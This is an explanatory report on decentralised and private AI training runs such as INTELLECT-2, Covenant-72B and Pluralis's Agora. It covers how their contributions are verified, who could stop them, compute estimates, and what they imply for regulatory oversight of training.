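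Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many places than other training because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and the machines that do this don't need to communicate with one another. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this to train a 32-billion-weight model over two weeks without DiLoCo. Contributors' machines attempted mathematics and programming problems, and one trusted cluster learned from the results and updated the weights. Epoch AI puts the number of contributing nodes at more than 800. Together they did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster.

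A contribution went through these stages:

1. A contributor installed Prime Intellect's software, which checked the machine's GPU, memory and connection and registered it on a shared ledger.
2. A central program, the orchestrator, invited the machine to join. The machine then sent regular signals, and the orchestrator dropped it if too many went missing.
3. Relay servers sent out the latest weights, a 62 GB file that took 14 minutes on average to reach all the nodes.
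4. The machine generated its attempts. A formula based on its ledger address chose the problems, so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones.
5. A validator, a trusted node that checks work, examined a random sample of the submitted attempts. If an attempt failed, the system rejected the file, penalised the contributor and removed the machine.
6. The cluster trained on the accepted attempts and produced new weights.

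Contributors earn rewards for accepted work, so they might run a smaller, cheaper model and pass off its answers as the correct model's. To prevent this, each machine had to submit a fingerprint of the model's internal state for every 32 tokens. The validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model can process existing text all at once. Producing the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%.

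These checks establish that a machine did the right work, but not who owns the machine or where it is. The paper's acknowledgements list many contributors by online nickname.

The INTELLECT-2 training run in 2025 was open to almost anyone with a suitable GPU, yet Prime Intellect could have ended it at any time by switching off the training cluster or the orchestrator. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the orchestrator as a potential single point of failure and plan to replace it with a decentralised system. But an order to stop the run could not have recalled the model, because contributors already had copies of its weights.

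### Later runs and who controlled them

Covenant-72B went further by letting outsiders update the model itself. Its organisers registered and rewarded participants through a blockchain, a shared ledger with no single owner. In each round, a validator tested some of the submitted changes on small samples of data to see whether they improved the model. It also tested whether a change helped more on the participant's own share of the data than on other data. If the change didn't, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, so the validator gave them a negative score. To limit the harm from a faulty or malicious submission, the system scaled the changes so that no single one could dominate the average.

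The organisers accepted changes from at most 20 participants per round, and from 16.9 on average. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues can't give an exact number because accounts on the blockchain can change hands. This would also be a serious problem for anyone trying to check ownership.

Joining also required at least eight B200 GPUs. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* puts the cost at about $50 an hour and concludes that almost nobody can join such a run. Macrocosmos AI is promoting a competing method, but its objection is reasonable. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have 160 in total, less than half the number that the November rule lets a restricted customer rent without a licence.

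Pluralis Research split its model into seven parts so that each machine had to hold only one, which greatly reduced the hardware needed to take part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run on 330 contributed nodes, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as one on a central cluster of H100s, and the model was almost as good as one trained centrally. Rahman and Tajdari note that regulatory proposals generally don't cover consumer GPUs.

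No participant in the Pluralis run received the complete model, so a contributor who was told to stop could not have continued alone. In Covenant-72B, by contrast, each participant had a full copy. Pluralis admitted new machines through a single gatekeeper program and ran the servers that saved checkpoints, so it could presumably have stopped the run or assembled the whole model itself.

### Cloud, local and scattered hardware compared

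The entries for on-premises clusters assume that the owner bought the system from a vendor such as Google or Microsoft. An owner who installs free software on ordinary servers has even less contact with outsiders, and the companies that sold the hardware may be the only ones who know the cluster exists.

| | Cloud fleet | Connected on-premises cluster | Air-gapped cluster | Scattered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
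| Customer identity | Provider knows who pays and can ask who owns the company | Vendor knows the buyer but not necessarily the users | Vendor knows the buyer but not necessarily the users | Organiser may know only a ledger account or nickname |
| Usage records | Provider's bills and scheduler logs | Owner's logs; vendor has billing data | Owner's logs only | Organiser's record of accepted work |
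| Telemetry | Provider collects it | Owner collects it and may share some | Owner collects it and keeps it on site | Participants' machines report to the organiser |
| Updates | Provider installs most of them | Owner installs them over the network | Staff carry them in on a drive | Participants install the organiser's software |
| Location | Provider's own sites | Delivery address; delay measurements possible | Delivery address or site survey; no remote measurement | Internet addresses, which can mislead |
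| Stopping | Provider ends jobs or cuts power | Owner; vendor can restrict some functions | Owner, or whoever controls the power supply | Organiser ends the run; participants can withdraw their own machines |
| Physical inspection | A few large sites | One site, if the owner or the law allows it | One site, possibly secret | Dozens or hundreds of small sites, some in homes |

Air-gapped clusters and training runs scattered over the internet are hard to inspect for opposite reasons. An inspector may know exactly where an air-gapped cluster is but learn nothing about its work without going inside. The organiser of a scattered run has to publish instructions to attract participants, so outsiders can follow its progress, but they may never find most of the machines.

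### How far scattered runs trail the largest ones

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, which gives an estimate of the size of each run:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

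In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest scattered runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of this kind so far. By the same calculation as in the table, it used about 1.6 times as much compute as the largest earlier run, which trained the 40-billion-weight model Consilience. This narrows the thousandfold gap only slightly. Macrocosmos AI has since announced a run with a model of about 100 billion weights, but the number of weights alone doesn't show how much compute the run used.

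The computation used in scattered training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and that used in the largest runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and, Epoch AI calculates, close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the faster rate can last, because the organisers would have to find enough hardware. The biggest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on home computers. At its peak speed, it could have done a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth around $30 billion, which would pay for a run of about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But Bitcoin attracted that investment by paying its participants well, and a training network would have to do the same.

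Existing networks may also be slower than Epoch AI's comparison implies. Epoch AI put the useful speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. By Lidin and colleagues' figures, the participants processed about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, which works out at only 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. At that speed, the network would need four to five years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the amount of training compute at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers.

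The amount of hardware outside the large clouds is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute in December 2025 was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, but did not divide the total between cloud companies and other owners. The largest data centres each held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, or less than 2%. One percent of the total is 157,000 H100s, almost ten times the cluster that trained Llama 3. If private owners held 5% (an assumed share), they would have more than twice as much compute as one of the largest data centres, though it would be spread over many sites and mostly in use for other work.

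### Does this undermine oversight?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that centralised training helps regulators because large data centres are easy to detect and few companies own them. Methods like DiLoCo could weaken this advantage. Epoch AI argues that regulators cannot use large data centres to control models that a decentralised project could train.

Some rules would not cover training runs spread across many locations. According to Ansari, the reporting requirement for computing clusters in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, applied only to those with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. A network linked at 1 gigabit per second would have been exempt regardless of how many chips it had.

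Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees Covenant-72B as a challenge to the political economy of AI, but he notes in *ImportAI 449* that the model only matches LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023. A lag of nearly three years would give governments some time to learn what a new kind of model can do before a scattered group could train one.

The largest runs will probably remain visible. A company that can afford them can also afford fast connections, and has little to gain from slow ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that developers will probably build sites of several gigawatts before they spread their training out. It also describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. The sites would need an average of more than 800 megawatts each, so none would be easy to hide, and one company could still order them all to stop. Transformer's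 *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* likewise gives the shortage of power in any one place as the main reason to spread training out.

This second argument is currently the stronger one for rules about the very largest runs, but it is weaker for rules with low thresholds and weaker still for reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, a model anyone could download, slightly in mathematics and programming. A scattered group can always start from the best model available for download, so the compute it uses itself may be a poor measure of what the finished model can do.

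Large private clusters are a more immediate problem than scattered networks. At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five months, and if the cluster were air-gapped, no outsider could monitor its work remotely. Its owner would still have to buy the chips and power them. At an assumed 1 kilowatt per GPU, including cooling, the cluster would draw 20 megawatts. Ansari mentions that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, drew only about 150 kilowatts on average, and a site using so little power would be much harder to tell from an ordinary business. A register of chip sales would therefore be the most useful tool against large hidden clusters, though it would miss smuggled chips.

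### Legitimate reasons for local control

Most owners who keep their hardware under their own control do so for reasons other than hiding activity from a regulator. Microsoft gives the examples of hospitals, banks and governments that have to keep data in-house, and oil rigs and factories with poor connections. A system without outside connections also gives attackers fewer ways in, so an AI developer worried about theft of its model's weights might disconnect its cluster.

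Local control also protects the owner from other people's mistakes and decisions. Google's June 2025 outage would not have affected a control plane running in the customer's own building. A government that depends on a foreign cloud could lose access during a political dispute, and it is reasonable for a defence ministry or a hospital service to plan for that. Scattered training also lets universities and small companies work on models that they couldn't afford to train alone.

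A rule that treated every disconnected cluster as suspicious would burden these owners for little gain. A hospital with 64 H100s would need more than 12 years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Regulators could require registration and occasional inspections only for clusters with more than, say, several thousand accelerators. Training runs spread over the internet would need a different rule that required the organiser to report the run and counted all the participants' machines together.

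Secret government clusters would remain the hardest case. A government can send its own security-cleared inspectors into a classified site, but it is unlikely to admit foreign ones. An international limit on training would have to cover these sites too, or each state could move its largest runs there.
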